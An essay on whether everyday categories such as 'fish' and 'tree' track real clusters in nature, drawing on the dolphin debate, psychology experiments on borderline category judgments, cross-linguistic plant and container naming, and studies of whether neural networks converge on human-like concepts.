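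In June 2021, Soares wrote that believing dolphins aren't fish required staggering definitional gymnastics. As Davis recounts in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Soares argued that anyone who defines "fish" by ancestry has to count mammals as fish, since mammals descend from fish. Soares later said he had stopped treating ancestry as the one true way to classify living things. A child who points at a dolphin and calls it a fish has noticed a real group, the animals that have adapted to life in the sea.

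Another participant imagined how whales came to be in both groups. Just after their ancestors separated from those of the land mammals, the two lineages might have been alike in 99 per cent of ways, and proto-whales might have resembled fish in only 1 per cent. Evolution then made whales more fish-like. If it continued for long enough, whales might eventually share more with fish than with cows. A person who weighs all properties together would then have to group them with fish, although their ancestry, and so their place in a classification based on it, would be unchanged.

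Dupré, the promiscuous realist, thinks usage settles whether whales are fish in the everyday sense. In The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?*, he suggests that whales really were fish when ordinary people believed they were, and that they are not fish now that almost all educated people are confident they aren't. That may be true of the word "fish", but it doesn't answer Davis's question of which grouping supports better predictions.

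### What it costs to move a boundary

The dispute about whales is mainly about which axes to use. People who agree on the axes can still place a boundary in different positions, and moving it causes more disruption when more things lie between the old position and the new one.

Suppose a valley has equal numbers of short and tall plants, with average heights of 2 and 8 metres and a standard deviation of 1 metre in each group. A botanist hears only whether a plant is labelled "short" or "tall" and guesses that its height is the average for plants with that label. The table shows how accurate her guesses are for different boundaries between "short" and "tall".

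| Boundary | Plants whose label differs from the one they get at 5 m | Average squared error (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | none | 1.00 |
| 6 m | 1.1% | 1.08 |
| 7 m | 7.9% | 2.15 |
| 8 m | 25% | 5.19 |
| No categories | – | 10.00 |

Moving the boundary from 5 metres to 6 changes the label of about one plant in ninety and makes the guesses only slightly worse. Alexander's view fits such cases well, as when a town prefers 6 metres because of an old by-law. Moving the boundary to 8 metres cuts the tall group in half and makes the error about five times as large. Davis has this sort of increase in error in mind, and the town can't avoid it by preferring a different word.

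Goals can also be a good reason to move a boundary. Suppose a forester judges from height alone which group a plant came from, and mistaking a short plant for a tall one is ten times as bad for her as the opposite mistake. She should call a plant tall only when the odds that it came from the tall group are at least ten to one, which in this valley means above 5.38 metres. Even if the mistake were a hundred times as bad, the boundary would move only to 5.77 metres. Because the groups are far apart, very different goals lead to nearly the same boundary.

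If the two groups average 4 and 6 metres instead, with the same spread, they overlap so much that there is no dip between them. The forester for whom one kind of mistake is ten times as bad as the other should then put her boundary at 6.15 metres, above the height of the average tall plant. Someone with the opposite priorities should put it at 3.85 metres. They would label most of the plants in the valley differently, even though both used the same facts about the two groups. Castorena and colleagues' stem measurements suggest that trees and shrubs are more like this second valley, while apples and oranges are more like the first.

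## Do different people, languages and machines draw the same boundaries?

People with different goals can reasonably put the boundary between two groups in different places if the groups overlap, but nearly everyone should agree if there is a wide gap between them. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s by asking people whether various things, including borderline cases, belong to everyday categories.

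### Is a parachute a vehicle?

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students 540 questions, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and later asked them again. Another 24 students rated how typical each item was of its category. The first group agreed about highly typical items and unrelated ones (a chair is furniture, a cucumber is not), but often disagreed about items of middling typicality, such as whether bookends are furniture.

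*A probabilistic threshold model* (Verheyen, Hampton and Storms, 2010) illustrates the pattern with the category "vehicle". Every student counted a car as a vehicle and nobody counted an apartment. A parachute had an average typicality of 4.38 out of 10, and students called it a vehicle in 52 per cent of their answers. Thirty per cent of them changed their minds about it between two sessions a month apart. Over all the questions, students gave the minority answer 17 per cent of the time and changed their own answer 12 per cent of the time, according to *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019). Hampton and two colleagues repeated the study in 2006 and got similar figures, 19 and 10 per cent.

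Only 30 per cent of the students changed their answer about the parachute between sessions, whereas about half would have if they had all guessed at random. A student therefore agreed with her own earlier answer about 70 per cent of the time, but with another student's only about half the time. She may have remembered some of her answers, though probably not many out of 540 after a month. Hampton and Passanisi also found that people were more consistent with themselves than with one another when they rated the typicality of items and the importance of features on two occasions. At least part of the disagreement therefore comes from lasting differences between individuals.

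Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed the 1978 answers and found that the chance of a "yes" rose along a smooth curve as typicality increased. Some items did not fit the curve. If something looked like a member of the category but had a different underlying nature, its appearance tended to raise its typicality, but its nature had more influence on whether people counted it as a member.

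Even so, people did not always classify things by their underlying nature. In another of Hampton's experiments, people read about a fruit that had grown on an orange tree but looked and tasted like a lemon because of special growing conditions. Only a third said it was really an orange. On Kripke and Putnam's theory of names, the other two thirds seem to be wrong, since the fruit came from an orange tree. But Hampton points out that they may have believed the growing conditions had changed the fruit's physical nature, or they may not have been thinking about species at all.

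### A cup that widens into a bowl

The items in a typicality study differ in many ways at once, so the linguist William Labov changed one property at a time. For "The Boundaries of Words and Their Meanings" (1973), he drew a series of cups of the same depth, each wider than the last, and asked people to name them. Nearly everyone called the narrowest one a cup. As the drawings got wider, more and more people said "bowl", but there was no single width at which everyone switched. When Labov asked people to imagine the same containers full of mashed potato, they began to say "bowl" at narrower widths.

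Labov summarised his results in a formula. A round container is a cup if the ratio of its depth to its width is within some distance of 1, and each cup-like feature, such as a handle or a use for hot drinks, increases the distance allowed. Suppose, with invented figures, that a handle allows a distance of 0.2 and hot drinks add 0.3. A container 10 centimetres wide that has a handle but holds no hot drinks must be at least 8 centimetres deep to be a cup. If people also drink coffee from it, 5 centimetres is enough. So "cup" has no single boundary in shape, because the boundary depends on the object's other features. "Tree" may work similarly if people accept a shorter plant when it has a single neat trunk.

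The mashed potato changed where people drew the boundary even though the container's shape stayed the same, which supports the view that categories depend on what people are doing. But in later experiments with categories such as fruit and furniture, telling people that they were classifying things for a technical or a practical purpose mostly made no difference to their answers.

### Different cut-offs or different criteria?

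Two gardeners may disagree about whether a three-metre plant is a tree because one requires a height of three metres and the other four, or because one goes by height and the other by the number of stems. In *A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity*, Verheyen and Storms (2013) call a difference in cut-offs vagueness and a difference in criteria ambiguity. Their method can distinguish the two without asking people to explain their answers.

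If everyone uses the same criteria, they should all rank the items in the same order, even if some people accept more of them than others. Verheyen, Hampton and Storms had already described this case with the Rasch model, which statisticians developed to analyse aptitude tests. Each item has a position $\beta$ on a scale, showing how well it meets the criteria, and each person has a cut-off $\theta$ on the same scale. The probability that the person accepts the item is

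$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\beta - \theta)}}$$

where $\alpha$ measures how sharply people's answers change around their cut-offs. Suppose $\alpha$ is 2, a borderline item is at 0, a lenient person has a cut-off of −1 and a strict person has one of +1. The lenient person accepts the item 88 per cent of the time and the strict one 12 per cent. Each has a 21 per cent chance of answering differently the next time, but they have a 79 per cent chance of disagreeing with each other. The model can therefore explain why people agree with themselves more than with others, without assuming that anyone's cut-off moves.

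If people use different criteria, they will rank the items in different orders. For example, someone who thinks sport requires physical effort will rank hiking above darts, while someone who thinks it requires rules and competition will do the opposite. Verheyen and Storms therefore fitted a mixture model in which the clusters are groups of people. Each group has its own ranking of the items, and each person has their own cut-off. They fitted the model to yes-or-no answers from 250 psychology students in Leuven, Belgium, about 24 items for each of eight categories. They chose the number of groups using a score that rewards a close fit to the data but penalises extra groups.

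| Category | Groups found | Share of students in each | Correlation between the groups' item positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits, vegetables, furniture | 1 | 100% | – |
| Sports | 2 | 51%, 49% | 0.91 |
| Tools | 2 | 54%, 46% | 0.89 |
| Insects | 2 | 72%, 28% | 0.79 |
| Fish | 2 | 79%, 21% | 0.73 |
| Sciences | 3 | 46%, 31%, 23% | 0.73 to 0.77 |

The groups, made up of students at one university, agree on most items, as one would expect of people who talk to one another every day, but they treat a few borderline items very differently. The larger group for fish was more likely to accept a whale than an oyster, while the smaller group was more likely to accept an oyster.

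The students seem to have used the same criteria for fruit. Items that people described as sweet, rich in vitamins, used in desserts or growing on trees were more likely to count as fruit, and the students disagreed mainly about how well an item had to fit this description. But the result doesn't show that everybody has the same concept of fruit. The score penalises extra groups heavily, so it could miss a small minority with different criteria, and these students were similar in age and education and shopped at similar supermarkets.

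A person's criteria can also change. In the 2019 study, 60 students answered 132 questions twice, about a month apart. Half of the categories were ordinary ones (fish, sports and tools), and half were ones that few people would already have had in mind, such as things to rescue from a burning house. The students changed about 16 per cent of their answers for the ordinary categories and 19 per cent for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. For all but eight of the 132 items, at least one student changed their answer. The eight included goldfish, trout, tennis and hammers.

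Verheyen and colleagues then used the mixture model to assign each student to a group in each session. They found that 73 per cent of the students changed groups in at least one of the six categories. Some of these changes could be errors, because the model had at most 24 answers per student in each category. But students who changed groups tended to belong clearly to one group in the first session and clearly to the other in the second, a pattern that random error is less likely to produce. The experimenters had also chosen mostly borderline items, so the figures exaggerate how often people change their minds about the things they usually encounter.

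A gardener may therefore disagree with her neighbour in June about whether a plant is a tree, then agree with him in July because she is now thinking about its height instead of its stems. Telling her the plant's exact height in June would not have settled the disagreement.

### Do people agree about the best example of a tree?

People can disagree about what counts as a tree, and the experiment closest to the gardeners' dispute suggests that they don't fully agree about which trees are the best examples either. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area and 20 students to rate how good an example of a tree each of 48 local species was. The experts were taxonomists, landscapers and people who maintained trees in parks.

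The experts preferred tall species. If the best example of a category is the centre of its cluster, they should have preferred species of average height that resemble many others. Their three favourites, the white oak, the sugar maple and the bur oak, typically grow to about 21 metres, while the average for all 48 species is about 15 metres and their three lowest-ranked species grow to about 4. The experts also marked down "weed trees", which have weak wood, drop a lot of litter or grow where nobody wants them. The eastern cottonwood is the tallest species on the list, but they ranked it only 29th, probably because many of them considered it a weed.

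The students mostly gave high ratings to trees they had heard of. The Amur maple was an exception. Few of them knew it, but they ranked it first, apparently because it was called a maple. The experts, who knew it grows to only about five metres, ranked it 46th. The sweet crab apple was one of the species most familiar to the students, but they ranked it 19th, perhaps because it is small and has showy flowers. The experts ranked it 34th.

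Lynch and colleagues could not say what the experts gained from valuing height. They suggested that height distinguishes trees from other plants, which would make the tallest species the furthest from being shrubs. But the experts preferred taller species across the whole range of heights, not just near the border with shrubs.

The results are a problem for theories that derive a boundary from the best examples on either side. Suppose the boundary between trees and shrubs is halfway between the heights of the best example of each, and the best shrub is one metre tall. Raising the height of the best tree from the average of 15 metres to 21 metres would then move the boundary from 8 metres to 11. It seems unlikely that tree experts refuse to call a ten-metre plant a tree because their best example is taller than average. But Lynch and colleagues did not ask where the boundary was, and the lowest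 rating on their scale could mean either a very poor example or not a tree at all.

Culture also affects which members of a category people consider the best examples. Lynch and colleagues describe a study by the anthropologist Scott Atran in which American students and Itzaj Maya people in Guatemala looked at pictures of 104 Central American birds. Both groups judged small perching birds to be the most similar to other birds, and the Americans also considered them the truest birds. The Itzaj instead chose birds such as the turkey, and said the wild turkey was a true bird because it was beautiful and had tasty meat. Both groups seem to have noticed the same cluster but disagreed about which members represented it best.

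Marti, Wu and colleagues, in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), looked for different versions of a concept in a much larger sample. They recruited 1,799 people online and asked half of them about animals and half about American politicians. A typical question was whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 such questions twice. People repeated their own answer 88 per cent of the time, but two people picked at random agreed only about half the time.

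The team sorted people into groups who answered alike, then used a method ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey missed. They estimated that each common noun has at least ten to thirty versions of its meaning in the population. People were mostly unaware of this and overestimated how many others would agree with them.

People can have different versions of a concept, by the standard of Marti and colleagues, and still apply it to the same things, so this result is weaker evidence against shared concepts than it sounds. For example, two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a chicken or an eagle and still pick out exactly the same birds as finches. The 88 per cent figure would probably be lower after a month, since each person answered all the questions in one experiment.

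### Words for trees and words for bottles

People who speak the same language learn its categories partly from one another. Agreement between languages that developed far apart is better evidence about the world, because their speakers could not have copied each other's boundaries.

The anthropologist Brent Berlin and two botanists studied how the Tzeltal, a Maya people in southern Mexico, name plants. Their book, *Principles of Tzeltal Plant Classification* (1974), lists 471 basic names, comparable to "oak" or "pine". About three quarters of these belonged to one of four broader groups, which correspond roughly to trees, vines, grasses and other herbs. Most of the rest were names for cultivated plants, such as maize, or plants with unusual shapes, such as cacti. Berlin argued that people everywhere find the groups with basic names easiest to notice, because the plants in each are alike in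 many ways. The broader groups depend on only a few features, such as size and type of stem.

In "Folk Botanical Life-Forms" (1977), Cecil Brown compared words for these broader groups across 105 languages. He concluded that languages tend to acquire them in a fairly regular order, with "tree" first and words for vines and bushes usually later. Brown counted a word as meaning "tree" if it covered plants that were mainly woody and large compared with the other plants in the area. In a region of low scrub, a word for "tree" could therefore cover plants a forester would call shrubs.

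Brown's survey is good evidence that people in many places notice large woody plants, but much weaker evidence that they agree on which plants count as trees. Brown's definition of "large" varies with the local vegetation, and dictionaries that translate a word as "tree" rarely specify whether the word includes bamboo or a three-metre hazel. Robert Randall and Eugene Hunn also criticised Brown in "Do Life-Forms Evolve or Do Uses for Life?" (1984) for fitting local words to definitions chosen in advance and for neglecting how people use plants.

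Many languages have one word for both trees and wood, such as *derevo* in Russian and *ki* in Japanese. Stanley Witkowski, Cecil Brown and Paul Chase found this in about two thirds of the languages they sampled for "Where Do Tree Terms Come From?" (1981). They argued that the word often meant "wood" first and that speakers later extended it to trees. If so, many people may have named trees because they needed fuel and timber.

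People can use one word for two things without confusing them. A Russian speaker knows that a table is not a tree, just as an English speaker can tell the bank of a river from a bank that lends money. So a word's range is an unreliable guide to the concepts of the people who use it.

Barbara Malt and her colleagues tested this in "Knowing versus Naming" (1999). They asked some speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese to name 60 household containers, such as bottles, jars and jugs, and others to sort them by similarity. English speakers mainly used seven names, Spanish speakers fifteen and Chinese speakers five, and the most common Chinese name covered most of what English speakers called bottles or jars. But all three groups sorted the containers in much the same way. Their similarity judgements correlated at around 0.9, while their naming patterns correlated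 far less.

So people can see the same similarities and still draw different boundaries when they name things. Malt and her colleagues thought that the names partly reflected each language's history, since a new container may get its name from one it replaced or resembles. The result fits Wentworth's hypothesis fairly well if concepts are the similarities people notice, but badly if they are the meanings of words. Names for containers are especially likely to differ in this way, because manufacturers make many shapes between a bottle and a jar. A similar test with apples, pears and oranges would probably show closer agreement about names.

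### Do machines converge?

People everywhere have similar brains and eyes, so their agreement might come from human biology rather than from the plants. Machines don't share that biology. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks with different designs and training data are converging on the same representation of reality. A network represents each picture or sentence as a long list of numbers, which is a point in a feature space learned during training. Two networks have similar representations if they place the same things close together.

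Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models using about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it, and the ten captions that the language model placed nearest to that picture's caption. They then scored the two models by the average fraction of these neighbours that were on both lists. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. This was still much higher than the 0.01 or so expected by chance. They left open whether the rest of the difference was noise or real disagreement.

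The hypothesis has since gained some support. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one model's representations of text into another's without any matched examples, which would be very hard if the two feature spaces had unrelated shapes. But they translated only representations of text, though one of the models had also learned from pictures, so the result doesn't show that text and pictures lead to the same concepts.

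*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, found that some similarity scores rise simply because networks get larger, even if their representations have nothing in common. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores they got after shuffling the data. Most of the apparent convergence in overall structure then disappeared. Models of different types still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

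Measuring height in doublings instead of metres moved the four-metre plant into the tall cluster, but in a crowded valley the same change would leave most plants' nearest neighbours unchanged. Two networks could therefore give nearly every plant the same nearest neighbours and still put the boundary between trees and shrubs in different places.

Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with people more directly in *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025). They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies, including McCloskey and Glucksberg's. They then clustered the models' representations of the words and compared the clusters with the human categories. The clusters matched the categories much better than chance, but the items the models placed closest to a category's name were often not the ones people considered the best examples.

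The comparison relied largely on the numbers that a model stores for single words, and a model may distinguish items better when they appear in a sentence. It also used human averages, although individuals often differ from the average. A fairer test of category boundaries would treat a model as one more student in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment. If its answers differed from the majority's about 17 per cent of the time, mostly on items such as parachutes, they would be no more unusual than a typical student's.

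Multimodal models, which process pictures as well as text, seem closer to people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues gave two models three everyday objects at a time, from a set of 1,854, and asked which was the odd one out. One model read the objects' names and the other saw pictures. Each gave 4.7 million answers, about as many as researchers had already collected from people. For both models and for people, 66 dimensions were enough to predict the choices well. Many of the models' dimensions had obvious meanings, such as whether something was an animal or food. Both models are now several generations old, so newer ones may well do better.

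In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Florian Mahner and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to networks trained on images. The networks relied more on visual properties, while people relied more on what the objects were. Two systems can therefore make similar choices for different reasons.

Odd-one-out tests also reveal very little about boundary cases. If 30 of the 1,854 objects were fruits (an invented figure), only about 18 of 4.7 million random sets of three would contain only fruits. Most of the other sets test much coarser distinctions, such as telling an apple from a hammer. A model could therefore do very well on this test and still fail to classify borderline cases such as a crab apple.

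### World or shared data?

Even if machines agreed with people about every boundary case, such as the crab apple, they might have learned the boundaries from people. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and vision models learn mostly from photographs that people took. Someone who photographs a tree usually chooses a good example, puts it in the middle of the picture, and may write a caption that calls it a tree. A network trained on millions of such pictures could learn the human category even if plants formed no cluster.

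In *Categorization in the Wild*, Frermann and Lapata (2021) show how hard it is to avoid this problem. They trained models on Wikipedia articles in English, German, French, Chinese and Arabic to test whether the models would group words such as "apple" and "dog" into sensible categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with human categories, their best model's scores ranged from 0.36 in Arabic to 0.48 in English, while random grouping scored about 0.16. These results are limited evidence that the five languages converge on the same categories, because native speakers had translated the human categories from English, and articles about apples in different languages draw on many of the same facts, books and editors.

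The wording of the text also affected the categories directly. The French model put *langue* and *bibliothèque*, the translations of "tongue" and "bookcase", into a category of their own. *Langue* also means "language" and *bibliothèque* also means "library", so both often appear near words about writing. A model that learned from the objects themselves would have no basis for grouping tongues with bookcases.

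Models in the sciences provide a partial check because they learn more from measurements and simulations than from prose. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025), by Sathya Edamadaka and colleagues, compared nearly sixty models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some used strings of symbols and others used atomic positions, but the better models tended to represent the same molecules in similar ways. How people talk about molecules does not easily explain this similarity. However, chemists chose which molecules to include, and when given structures very unlike their training data, most of the models lost much of the information that distinguishes one structure from another. Molecules are also an easy case because their atoms belong to distinct elements.

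Researchers would have to vary the world while holding the shared data fixed, or the reverse, to separate the influence of the two. They could do this with two versions of a simulated valley. In one, few plants are between 3.5 and 4.5 metres tall, and the plants on either side of this gap differ in many other ways, such as lifespan and shade. In the other, height and these other properties vary smoothly. Each version comes with simulated texts that contain a word for "tree", which applies to plants above 3 metres in half of the texts and above 6 metres in the other half. The researchers would train many networks with different designs to predict the plants' unseen properties, then look for the height at which each network's representation changes most abruptly.

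| Valley | Texts used in training | Boundary if the world decides | Boundary if the texts decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap around 4 m | "Tree" means above 3 m | about 4 m | 3 m |
| Gap around 4 m | "Tree" means above 6 m | about 4 m | 6 m |
| No gap | "Tree" means above 3 m | no stable boundary | 3 m |
| No gap | "Tree" means above 6 m | no stable boundary | 6 m |

The researchers would also need networks trained only on the plants, not on text. If these networks all drew the boundary at the gap in the first valley but drew different boundaries in the second, which has no gap, the gap would best explain their agreement in the first. If they drew the same boundary even in the second valley, the cause would probably be something the networks had in common, such as a bias toward certain kinds of pattern.

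A simulation can't show whether real plants have such a gap, so researchers would have to study plants outdoors. They could choose plots of land at random and scan everything that grows there with laser, radar and heat sensors, without using photographs, captions or species lists. They would then train separate networks on data from different sensors to predict how each plot changes over the following years. After that, they would ask local people, in several languages, which of the plants were trees. Agreement about oaks and lavender would be modest evidence that the world shapes the category, and agreement about the three-metre plants would be much stronger evidence. The studies of people make the stronger result unlikely, because people don't agree with each other about such cases.

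A capable network given both data on the plants and the texts would probably learn two boundaries, one where the plants change and another where people start to use the word. It would resemble the speakers in Malt's experiment, who sorted the containers similarly but named them differently.
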